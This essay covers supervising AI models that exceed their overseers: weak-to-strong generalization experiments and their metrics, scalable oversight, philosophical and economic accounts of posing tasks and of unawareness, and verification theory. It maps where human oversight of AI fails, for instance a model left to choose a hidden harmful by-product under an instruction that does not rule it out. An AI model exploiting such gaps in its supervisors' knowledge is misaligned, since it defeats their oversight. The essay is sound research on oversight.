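# Supervising AI on Problems the Supervisor Cannot Formulate

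## How weak supervisors train strong models, and who writes the question

Developers train AI models partly on judgments from a supervisor, either a person or another model standing in for one, who marks outputs as right or wrong, better or worse. Training shifts the model towards the outputs that earned approval. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, have spent years studying what happens once a model is more capable than its supervisor at the task. Most of that work covers cases where the supervisor has a question but cannot tell whether the model's answer, such as a proof or a program, is any good. But a model that does research, strategy or design beyond human ability may also work on problems that its supervisors would never have thought to state, and then the difficulty starts before there is an answer to judge. Few researchers have studied that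 case directly. In the closest experiments, a weak model supervises a strong one.

The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing two or more responses to the same request and picking the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that it scores highly. This works well as long as the people can tell good responses from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. The reward model would still learn from the reviewer's verdicts,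 but nobody knows how that training would affect behaviour that people cannot check.

### The experiment

Burns and colleagues had no broadly superhuman model to test, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model.

One of the 22 language datasets the researchers used is SciQ, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. They turned the questions into question-and-answer pairs, labeled 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and split the pairs into two halves. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the correct labels. They then ran it on the second half and kept its predictions, each a probability that the answer is right, as weak labels. A fair number of these labels are wrong. Next, they trained a large model on the second half using only the weak labels. Finally,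 they trained a large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do under perfect supervision, and called its score the strong ceiling.

They repeated the procedure on chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best first move, and on reward modelling, where it had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a human labeller had preferred. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

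To compare results across tasks, the researchers defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The strong model has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the poor labels.

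When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, a small gain in accuracy can produce a large change in PGR. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raised the PGR of a Llama 3 model on grade-school maths from 7% to 120%. The model's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, which implies that the supervisor and ceiling were less than six points apart.

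Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong model could outperform its weak supervisor because of pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. A large model has probably learned most of what the task requires during that phase. The weak labels then need only indicate which task the supervisor has in mind, and they can do that while being wrong fairly often. The procedure could still achieve little, because training pushes the strong model to reproduce the labels, including their mistakes, and a perfect copy of the supervisor has a PGR of zero.

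### What the strong models recovered

The hope proved partly right. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained in the plain way on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, by the researchers' own summary, though for the very smallest supervisor and the largest student the median was nearer 25%. A change to the training objective lifted that median to nearly 80%. The new objective, which they called an auxiliary confidence loss, was

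$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the strong model's prediction for an input $x$, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is $f(x)$ rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold $t$. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the mismatch between a prediction and its target. For the largest models, the weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 early in training. After that, three quarters of the weight is on the strong model's own rounded prediction, so the model can keep a confident answer even when the weak label contradicts it. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the resulting model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

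The method did worse in other settings. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, although passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped. On reward modeling, plain training recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations added 10 to 20 points. Reward modeling is the task closest to how developers align products, and the method did worst on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

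Researchers have since improved these results, at least on tasks with known answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the weak model's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels that scored well. On multiple-choice questions, strong models trained on those labels were statistically indistinguishable from models trained on correct labels in five of eight settings, and better in one. The paper's "recovery" score is not comparable to PGR, because its baseline is the untrained strong model rather than the weak supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a PGR of 0.23 by hand, while AI agents that searched for better methods reached 0.97.

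The gains are less reliable than the best figures suggest. In text-classification tests on data unlike the training data, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that plain training recovered about 11% of the gap for one pair of models and 30% for another. The confidence loss recovered only 0.5% and 18%, while a newer method that uses three weak models recovered 75% and 86%. The gains also depend on the supervisor. In preliminary runs for *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), training on labels from three especially weak supervisors lowered the strong model's accuracy on some tasks, and the researchers excluded those supervisors from their analysis.

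### Two differences that the researchers named

Burns and colleagues were open about where their analogy might break, and they singled out two places.

They called the first imitation saliency. A future model that has read vast amounts of human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so under human supervision it may learn to output that, including the errors. Today's large models have had no comparable practice at predicting small models. The larger the student was, the less often it repeated its supervisor's mistakes, which makes the results look better than they should. The researchers tested an extreme case by writing the weak label into the prompt, so that copying it was trivial. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from roughly 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The test is synthetic, and no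 one knows how closely human errors will resemble it, but it suggests that much of the effect depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

The second difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4 trained on text written by people, which very probably included questions much like those in SciQ, so its training data already contained examples of people performing the task well. There will be no such examples of superhuman skills, so they may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a simple classifier built on a vision model pretrained without labels. The supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%, so leakage cannot fully explain why students outperform their supervisors.

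Language models do seem to need some kind of pretraining to surpass weak supervisors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and found that students began to surpass their supervisors only after enough pretraining. This fits the idea that weak labels bring out what a model has already learned. It leaves open whether the model must have learned general concepts or have seen something close to the answers. For superhuman tasks, only general concepts would be available.

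### Who wrote the questions

Both differences concern how a strong model responds to labels. Another difference concerns where the inputs come from. In every setting, the weak supervisor contributed only labels, on items that somebody else had prepared. SciQ's questions, candidate answers and key existed before the experiment, and the weak supervisor learned what counts as correct from that key. The other language datasets were also published benchmarks. The chess positions came from the puzzle database of lichess.org. Each item in the reward-modeling data began with a conversation ending in a user's message, followed by responses that the weak model had no part in choosing.

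The people who wrote or assembled the benchmarks were more capable than the supervisor. A GPT-2-level model could hardly have produced a sound science exam. In the situation that the experiment stands for, the human who labels the outputs is often also the one who must think of the request, and the model surpasses that person at both. The experiment weakens the labeller but still uses questions from capable people. Burns and colleagues do not make this point, which is inferred from how they assembled their data.

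They come near the subject twice, in appendices. In appendix C they train models on easy examples with correct labels and test them on hard ones. Chess models trained only on puzzles rated 800 or less in difficulty improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 and above they did no better than without this training. The experiment tests how much correct labels on easy problems help with hard ones. The hard puzzles were already available in the same database as the easy ones.

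Appendix G sketches how the method might help align a superhuman model that would carry out alignment research. Burns and colleagues list judgments worth drawing out of such a model: whether a behaviour endangers people, whether a statement is true, and whether code has a security hole. They add that people might query the model by hand as an "oracle". They list six assumptions behind the plan, without claiming the list is complete, but do not include the assumption that people can work out which queries to make.

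The omission may matter little for some uses. A person can write the question "Does this code have a security hole?" once and ask it about any program, including programs that no person could follow, and a safety classifier may not need much more than that. The omission matters more for automated research, because much of research is deciding what to investigate.

PGR cannot reveal the problem either. All three terms in the formula are scores on a test set with an answer key, so PGR is undefined for a question that nobody has written down. The later work also starts from existing questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues require the experimenter to have a set of unlabelled inputs from the target task, and Wen and colleagues drew theirs from existing datasets.

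Shi and colleagues are unusual in treating the quality of the questions as a variable. They sampled ten answers from the weak model for each maths problem and kept the problems on which its answers mostly agreed, since answers that agree tend to be correct. Label accuracy rose as they tightened the filter. But the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, the share from counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%, and past a certain point the strong model got worse. To fix this, they had the partly trained strong model answer the discarded problems and added back those it answered consistently. This worked because the benchmark's creators had already written the hard problems, so they were available to add back. Selecting by the supervisor's confidence narrowed the range of questions even when the list was already written. A supervisor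 who has to write the list would probably do worse, though no one in this line of work has tested that.

### Strengthening the supervisor instead

Weak-to-strong generalization accepts poor labels and relies on the strong model to learn the right lesson from them. Scalable oversight, the main alternative, tries to improve the labels. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh described the two as separate approaches to one problem and urged researchers to combine them. In one of his hybrids, a human rater can ask the model to criticize both of its responses before the rater picks one, and the reward model learns only from comparisons the rater felt confident about. In other oversight methods, models argue against each other (debate) or a person splits a task among model assistants (amplification).

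A supervisor with such help may give much better labels, but only after someone has posed the question. A critique needs a response, which needs a prompt, and a person can split up a task only after receiving it. Ansh sorts the domains in which people might want AI to act into those where people can do the work, those where they can only evaluate it, and those where they can do neither. This scheme has no separate category for problems that nobody has thought of. For the hardest domains, he suggests training models on comparably difficult work that people can check, such as designing cryptographic protocols, and hoping that the training carries over to alignment research. Even if it does, somebody has to say what the model should research.

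One commenter on Ansh's post proposed having the strong model write some of the questions. When the model is unsure what the supervisor wants, it would devise new test cases that distinguish between the possible interpretations and are simple enough for the supervisor to label well. These questions would only clarify a task that the supervisor had already set.

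## What it takes to pose a task

To pose a task is to state a problem and a success condition, which defines what counts as a solution and therefore which outputs the supervisor wants. Alignment researchers have no agreed account of what a person needs to do this. Work by philosophers on how people come to ask questions, and by economists on how people overlook possibilities, suggests four requirements. A supervisor must have the possibility in mind, have the concepts to state it, be able to give a success condition, and have a reason to choose this problem over others.

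### The four requirements

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates unawareness with a story about the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted one. Hart knew what regulations and driveways were, a permit would have settled the matter, and he had reason to check because he was paying for the house. If he had been uncertain about the rules, he could have telephoned the city, but the possibility of a restriction never crossed his mind. A remark from a neighbour would have been enough to make him aware of it.

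*On Knowing What One Does Not Know* (Wilholt, 2020) describes a physicist whom no such remark would help. He belongs to the Aristotelian tradition, in which heavenly bodies move in circles by nature, and he arguably lacks the concept of force he would need to ask what force keeps the planets on their paths. In Wilholt's account, he has not thought of the question either. To isolate the missing concept, suppose that a visitor convinces him that the planets' motion has some unknown cause, that accurate predictions would be the test of an account of it, and that the matter deserves his time. He could now commission better tables of planetary positions, but an astronomer could produce those by adding more circles to the old model, without anyone having asked about a force.

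A mathematician who asks a model for interesting new conjectures in number theory lacks a success condition. She has the idea, the vocabulary and a good reason to ask, but she cannot say what separates an interesting conjecture from a dull one. She may be able to recognize an interesting conjecture when she sees it, but that is a separate ability, and she can use it only after the model has produced some conjectures.

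Christopher Columbus lacked only a reason to commission a better estimate of how far Japan lies from the Canary Islands. He had asked the question and knew what an answer would look like, but he thought he already had the answer. Wilholt notes that the true distance is almost five times what Columbus believed. People can also know that they lack an answer and still see no point in looking for it. Physicists lost interest in the photovoltaic effect about two years after its discovery in 1839, although nobody could explain it. Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, got only scattered attention from 1784 until the early twentieth century, when it became evidence for atoms.

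A reason to pursue a question differs from the other requirements because a person can put the question into words without one. It belongs on the list because there are unlimited well-formed questions and budgets can cover only some of them. Wilholt's example of a question nobody will ever bother with is how many pebbles are on the roof of Bielefeld University's main building. He also points out that practical value lies in answers, so researchers often have to choose a question before anyone can know what pursuing it is worth.

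### Unposed, underspecified and wrongly stated tasks

An unposed task has no statement. An underspecified task has a statement that fits other problems besides the one the supervisor means. A wrongly stated task has a definite success condition that picks out the wrong outputs. Recent work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and collected on a public website has produced clear examples of the last two. Much of this work uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

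AI systems supplied the mathematics for Erdős problem 728, but people had to decide what the problem was. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the wording on the Erdős Problems website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Barreto, working with AI systems, obtained a proof of one version. Participants in the site's forum then settled on the version they took to be the real problem, and on 5 January 2026 Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to cover it. The extension worked, and a search found no earlier human solution.

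Erdős stated Problem 124 in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every positive whole number is a sum of distinct members of a given sequence. Nobody noticed until late November 2025, when Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, on the problem. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof of the weaker version and wrote it in Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* explains that this version was much easier to prove than the theorem Erdős intended. Some mathematicians were suspicious from the start. Within an hour of Anh Nguyễn opening the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm the statement, because the formal version seemed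 to have an issue.

The proof was valid. Lean can check that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of open problems written in Lean, distinguishes three ways in which a formal statement can differ from the intended problem. The translator can make a mistake. The informal text can leave out details, such as trivial cases that human readers exclude without being told. The informal text can also differ from what its author intended, as with problem 124. A Lean expert who does not know the field will find the first kind of error easiest to fix and the third hardest. Attempts to formalize problem 978 showed that the original question needed several extra hypotheses, including that a parameter $k$ is greater than 3 and not a power of two. The library's maintainers now run AI systems on the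 statements periodically, partly to find such errors.

Even a careful benchmark depends on a person's reading of the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 conjectures, each of which a model must prove or disprove in Lean. Fifty come from the existing library. Software translated the other 18, and one of the researchers checked each translation against the original problem. One problem did not fit the format because its answer is a number, the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the researchers replaced the problem with three conjectures, one for each value. *FrontierMath Erdős* explains that they chose formal proofs over the main alternative, requesting an object that a program can check, because most open problems require a proof of a general statement and have no such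 object. The success conditions a supervisor can write therefore limit which problems she can set.

In all these cases, somebody could compare the statement with what a mathematician had wanted to know. If a request is underspecified, a model can ask which reading the supervisor prefers, as the commenter on Ansh's post suggested. If it is wrongly stated, people may notice when the solution is surprisingly easy. If nobody has posed the task, neither can happen, because there is no statement or output to examine.

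### Meno's paradox

In the *Meno*, which Plato probably wrote around 385 BCE, Socrates and Meno try to say what virtue is. After several failures, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he does not know at all what it is, which of the things he does not know he will look for, and how he will recognize it if he finds it. Socrates restates the challenge as the dilemma that nobody can inquire into what he knows, since he has no need to, or into what he does not know, since he does not know what to look for.

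In *The Possibility of Inquiry*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gail Fine finds two objections in Meno's questions, one about choosing a target and the other about recognizing it. These closely match a supervisor's inability to pose a task and inability to recognize a solution.

The standard reply is that the dilemma leaves out everything between complete knowledge and complete ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* describes how Socrates illustrates this by asking an uneducated slave to double the area of a square. The slave's first answers are wrong, but questioning leads him to see that the right one follows from things he already believes, such as that a square has four equal sides. On Fine's reading, true beliefs that fall short of knowledge are enough to begin an inquiry, and Meno's objections hold only for someone whose mind is completely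 blank about the subject. Scholars dispute whether Plato meant this. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews assessment observes that Meno already seems to distinguish true belief from knowledge, which would make the reply strangely easy, and *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) questions whether Meno is talking about a mental blank at all.

However scholars settle this, the reply has a gap that matters for supervision. Socrates chooses the problem, states it and already knows the solution, so the slave never has to think of doubling a square. The lesson shows that a person can reach an answer he lacked, but not how he could have come up with the question.

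Wilholt answers the paradox differently. He argues that people direct their inquiries at questions rather than at unknown facts, and that one can have a question without having its answer. Suppose Tom doesn't know whom Sue married or whom Sally married, and that they married each other. The same fact would answer both of his questions, but the questions are distinct because he could have had one without the other. This resolves the paradox for anyone who already has a question, but it leaves unexplained how people come to have questions.

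### Questions whose answer a person cannot conceive

Sylvain Bromberger, a philosopher of language and science, studied people who have a question but no idea of its answer. Wilholt draws on two of his definitions. A person is in a *p-predicament* about a question if she believes it has a right answer but sees a decisive objection to any answer she can think of. She is in a *b-predicament* if the question does have a right answer but she cannot conceive of it, imagine it or put it together.

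Bromberger illustrates a p-predicament with a prison escape. Tom tunnels out, and his guards find the tunnel but cannot think of any way he could have disposed of the dirt. John tunnels out of another prison, and his guards see at once that he must have put the dirt in either the moat or a patch of garden. Neither group knows the answer, but only Tom's guards are in a p-predicament, because they have no candidate answers.

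The guards know that they are stuck, but a person in a b-predicament may not realize it. The nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier wanted to know why Mercury's orbit slowly turns in a way that the known planets could not fully explain. An undiscovered planet seemed to him a good candidate. The correct answer was general relativity, which nobody could have conceived at the time. He was in a b-predicament without being in a p-predicament.

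Yet Le Verrier could pose the question, so being unable to conceive an answer is different from being unable to ask. A supervisor with either limitation can still set a model to work, but she risks writing a success condition that excludes the right answer. If Le Verrier had asked for the planet that causes the leftover motion, no correct output could have met his request, whereas relativity would have met a request for whatever accounts for the motion. A supervisor who cannot conceive the right answer would therefore do better to describe what it must explain than what sort of thing it must be. Neither Bromberger nor Wilholt draws this lesson, but it follows from the case.

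Wilholt reserves the term "thoroughly opaque" for ignorance like the Aristotelian's, where a person's concepts and beliefs prevent her from stating the question or seeing that it makes sense. Scientists have escaped such ignorance by working on questions they could state. Einstein asked what he would observe if he chased a light beam at the speed of light. Bohr asked why the electron in a hydrogen atom does not spiral into the nucleus. Physicists could already understand both questions, and working on them led to new concepts that let them ask questions nobody could have asked earlier. A supervisor might therefore reach a problem she cannot yet pose by working on one she can, though she could not plan this in advance.

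### Why a list of possible states leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent what a person knows with a list $\Omega$ of all the states the world might be in. In each state $\omega$ the person considers a set of states $P(\omega)$ possible. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains, and she knows an event $E$ if it holds in every state that she considers possible:

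$$K(E) = \{\omega \in \Omega : P(\omega) \subseteq E\}$$

Uncertainty fits this scheme well. Someone unsure about rain considers some wet states and some dry ones possible. Unawareness can seem like a deeper form of uncertainty, in which she does not know $E$ and does not know that she does not know it.

Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes to show what goes wrong. If a man breaks in, the dog barks (state $a$). If a dog breaks in, the cat howls (state $b$). If nobody breaks in, both are quiet (state $c$). Holmes infers from the silence that nobody came. Watson infers nothing, so in state $c$ he still considers all three states possible. It follows from the definition that in state $c$ he does not know that a man broke in, does not know that he does not know it, and so on at every level. He seems unaware of the possibility, but it also follows that he is aware of being unaware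 of it. A person may suspect that something has escaped him, but he can hardly know which thing without having it in mind.

The trouble is general. Let $U(E)$ be the set of states in which a person is unaware of $E$, and let $\neg$ mark the complement of a set. Dekel and colleagues ask for three properties:

- If she is unaware of $E$, she does not know $E$ and does not know that she does not know it: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K \neg K(E)$.
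- She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event: $KU(E) = \varnothing$.
- If she is unaware of $E$, she is unaware of being unaware of it: $U(E) \subseteq UU(E)$.

Applying the last property, then the first and then the second gives

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega)$$

A person who is unaware of even one event does not know $\Omega$, the event that holds in every state. But standard models assume that everybody knows what is true in every state, so $K(\Omega) = \Omega$. Then $U(E)$, the set of states in which a person is unaware of $E$, is always empty, and nobody is ever unaware of anything. If we drop this assumption but still assume that people know whatever follows from what they know, then a person who is unaware of one event knows nothing at all.

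Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states to describe both how the economist thinks the world might be and how the person being modeled thinks it might be. If the person has never thought of something, her states should leave it out, but in a standard model every proposition is either true or false in every state. Some philosophers think the result applies less widely than economists suppose. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that ordinary state spaces can model two of them.

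### The repair, and a small case

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single list with a family of state spaces, one for each vocabulary, ordered from poorer to richer. A map called a projection takes each state in a richer space to the state it becomes in a poorer one when the extra vocabulary is deleted. The states that a person considers possible all belong to one space, which can be poorer than the space that describes the world in full. An event and its negation no longer cover every state, because some spaces are too poor to express either. A person whose possible states lie in one of those spaces is unaware of the event. The three properties now hold without implying that she knows nothing.

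The model also covers people with different blind spots. Suppose a firm is worth 100, an innovation would add 10, and a lawsuit would take away 10. The buyer has thought only of the innovation and the owner only of the lawsuit. Each believes the other has thought of neither. They trade at 100, both expecting to gain. Two parties can evidently have good reason to agree on terms even when neither sees everything relevant to the deal.

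For a supervisor and a strong model, three yes-or-no variables are enough. Say that the task is to design a treatment for drinking water. $A$ means that the water is free of bacteria and $B$ that it is clear. $C$ means that the treatment leaves behind a by-product that damages the kidneys, which only the model knows about. A full description of an outcome settles all three, so there are eight states. The supervisor's space has four, one for each combination of $A$ and $B$, and the projection $r$ deletes $C$:

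$$r(A, B, C) = r(A, B, \neg C) = (A, B)$$

Each instruction she can write specifies which of her four states count as successes, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible instructions, including one that every state satisfies and one that none does. With all three variables, there would be eight states and $2^8 = 256$ instructions. If two outcomes differ only in $C$, each of her 16 instructions counts either both or neither as successes. If she knew about the by-product, she would want only the outcome $(A, B, \neg C)$. The closest she can get is to ask for water that is clear and free of bacteria, but the harmful treatment satisfies that request as fully as the harmless one, so the choice between them is left entirely to the model. More careful drafting would not help, because she has already written the best of her 16 instructions.

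A real supervisor can also use general words. She could ask for water that is safe to drink, which rules out the by-product without naming it. This works when the unknown variable affects something she can name. But it leaves the model to decide what counts as safe, and whether she should rely on its judgment is a question about delegating to an agent who knows more of the options than she does.

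The formal model also does not distinguish between the first two requirements. Heifetz and colleagues treat all unawareness as a limit on vocabulary, although Hart had every word he needed. A supervisor who has merely overlooked $C$ can rewrite the instruction as soon as the AI mentions it, but if she lacks the concept, somebody has to teach it to her first.

### Whether some problems are beyond human statement

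Teaching may have limits. Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) argues that reality probably includes things that human beings could never conceive. Nagel imagines people whose minds stay at the level of nine-year-olds, who could talk and know a good deal about the world but could not understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. One of them would be wrong to argue that whatever lay beyond their concepts made no sense. Ordinary adults could be in the same position relative to other beings.

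Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the possibility of a way of thinking that people were wholly unable to interpret. To treat a creature's noises as language, he argued, an interpreter must take many of them to be true and work out what they say, which is already translation. If translation failed entirely, there would be no grounds for calling the noises speech. If it failed only in places, the interpreter would still be relying on many shared beliefs, and could not sharply separate a difference in concepts from a difference in opinion. Nagel replies that this confuses what exists with what people could recognize. His imagined nine-year-olds are a serious problem for Davidson's argument if it is meant to limit what there is to know, but the argument is stronger as a claim about communication. A model that talks with people about most things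 already shares a great deal with them, which gives it a starting point for explaining the rest.

David Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could explain. He relies partly on the theory of computation, according to which any general-purpose computer can compute whatever another can, given enough time and memory. If minds differ only in speed and memory, people can make up the difference with tools. Deutsch regards the claim that some things are beyond human understanding as little better than an appeal to the supernatural. His argument is weakest in moving from computing to understanding, because a person could carry out every operation of a program with pencil and paper and have no idea what the program was for.

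A supervisor who has to set a model's tasks by Friday is in much the same position whether Nagel, Davidson or Deutsch is right, though none of them was writing about such a case. If Nagel is right, there may be problems she could never state, however long she studied, and she could at best ask for effects she understands. If Davidson is right, a model that can talk to her can in principle explain what it has in mind, but the explanation has to build on what they already share and may take longer than she has. If Deutsch is right, she could learn any concept she needs, but it might take her ten years. The three views differ over what she could do with more time. On Nagel's view, she might study for ten years and still be unable to state the problem, and she couldn't know that in advance.

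## What it takes to recognize a solution

A mathematician can check some proofs in a month that she could not check in an afternoon, and even with a month she may miss a mistake. So the claim that somebody can recognize a solution means little until we know who or what does the checking, how much time and money the check may use, and how often it may be wrong.

### Checker, budget and error rate

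The checker may be a person, a committee, a computer program, or a person with an AI assistant. It can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. A supervisor can recognize solutions to a problem if her checker, working within the budget, keeps both kinds of failure below limits that she has stated:

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{right}) \le \varepsilon_2$$

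She needs both limits, because a reviewer who rejects everything never accepts a mistake but also never shows which outputs are good.

The budget for checking can matter as much as the checker's skill. In June 2025, discussing how developers might train models to write long proofs, the mathematician Terence Tao said, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A month later, three former medallists graded an OpenAI model's answers to the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. People can recognize a correct Olympiad proof, but not as often as a training run might require. Fewer people are qualified to check harder problems. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish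 without expert review.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, suggested a way to measure the error rate. An experimenter takes a real request and a model's response, and plants a subtle flaw in a copy of the response. Evaluators see either the original or the flawed copy, without knowing which, and some of them have an AI assistant. The experimenter then compares how often evaluators find the flaw with and without the assistant. Leike's team had tried this with summaries, and evaluators found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a model. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of real errors. Leike agreed that planted flaws should resemble the ones that models make naturally, and said that this could be difficult to arrange.

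Such a test also separates recognizing a solution from being persuaded by one. A supervisor who finds an answer convincing has recognized a solution only if a wrong answer would probably have failed to convince her. She cannot tell this from her own confidence, because she would feel just as confident if she had been fooled.

A person can recognize that a solution works without understanding why. Leike pointed out that anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game without following the winner's strategy. Mathematicians sometimes check proofs this way too. Phillip Engel, one of the experts Quanta Magazine interviewed about a recent proof whose write-up was hard to follow, said, "I did all the computations necessary to convince myself that it's true." He separately wrote a note to clarify the argument. A supervisor who only wants to know whether a theorem holds doesn't need to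 understand the argument, but she will need to if she wants to adapt the method to another problem.

### How a weak checker can verify a strong solver

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, has exact results about checkers that are weaker than solvers. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051 takes a search, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. The pair is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes the answer easy to check.

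A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every case whose answer is yes has such a certificate. If $L$ is the set of cases whose answer is yes, then

$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x, w) = 1$$

Here $x$ is the case, $w$ is the certificate, $V$ is a fast checking program, and the polynomial $p$ limits the certificate's length. Most computer scientists believe that NP includes problems that no fast program can solve without a certificate. If they are right, checking a certificate for one of those problems is easier than solving the problem.

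The definition guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. If a program has a security hole, a working attack proves it, and a person who could not have found the attack can still run it. If the program has no hole, there may be no comparably short proof, because the claim covers every possible attack. A supervisor who is given a million lines of code and told that they are safe may therefore have no short proof to check.

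A verifier who lacks a certificate can sometimes question the solver instead. In an interactive proof, a fast verifier asks random questions of an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. One such method, the sum-check protocol, tests a claimed total of a formula's values over every combination of 0 and 1 for its variables. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ terms, far too many to add up. For a two-variable example, let $g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1$. Its four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the true total is 11. Suppose a dishonest prover claims it is 12.

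1. The verifier asks for the sum over $y$, with $x$ left open. The honest reply is $7x + 2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To support its claim the prover must send something else, such as $8x + 2$, whose values add up to 12.
2. The verifier picks a number at random, say $x = 5$. The prover's formula gives 42, so the prover now has to defend the claim that $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 42$. The true sum is 37.
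3. The verifier asks for $g(5, y)$ with $y$ left open. The honest reply is $15y + 11$. The prover sends $20y + 11$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42.
4. The verifier picks $y = 4$ and works out $g(5, 4)$ for itself. The answer is 71, but the prover's formula gives 91, so the verifier rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover avoids detection only if the verifier picks the crossing point. The full protocol does all arithmetic modulo a large prime $q$. If there are $n$ variables, none raised to a power above $d$, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $nd/q$. With 100 variables, no power above 3, and a prime near a billion, that bound is about one in three million, and the verifier asks 100 questions and evaluates the formula once. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several other computer scientists, proved that every problem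 a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof with a fast verifier.

The error bound holds against any prover, however clever or dishonest, and nobody can promise such a bound for a human reviewer. But the verifier is given the formula and the claimed total, just as the person checking 83 × 97 is given 8051. Neither theory covers where the statement comes from or whether it was the right one to check, and a wrongly stated formal problem, such as Erdős problem 124, can pass every test. Both theories also require a statement precise enough for a program to work on, and few research questions are stated that precisely.

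### Posing and recognizing as separate abilities

The exact results assume a given statement of the task, so whether a supervisor can supply one is a separate question. She may be able to pose a task, recognize its solution, both, or neither.

| | Can recognize a solution | Cannot recognize a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Can pose the task | A student asks for the factors of 8051 and multiplies the two numbers she gets back. | A hospital asks for a million-line records system that no outsider can break into. Its reviewers cannot tell whether the program they receive meets that condition. |
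| Cannot pose the task | An engineer who has never heard of a harmful by-product receives a new water treatment, together with a laboratory test that detects the by-product. | A person with the mind of a nine-year-old receives a proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. |

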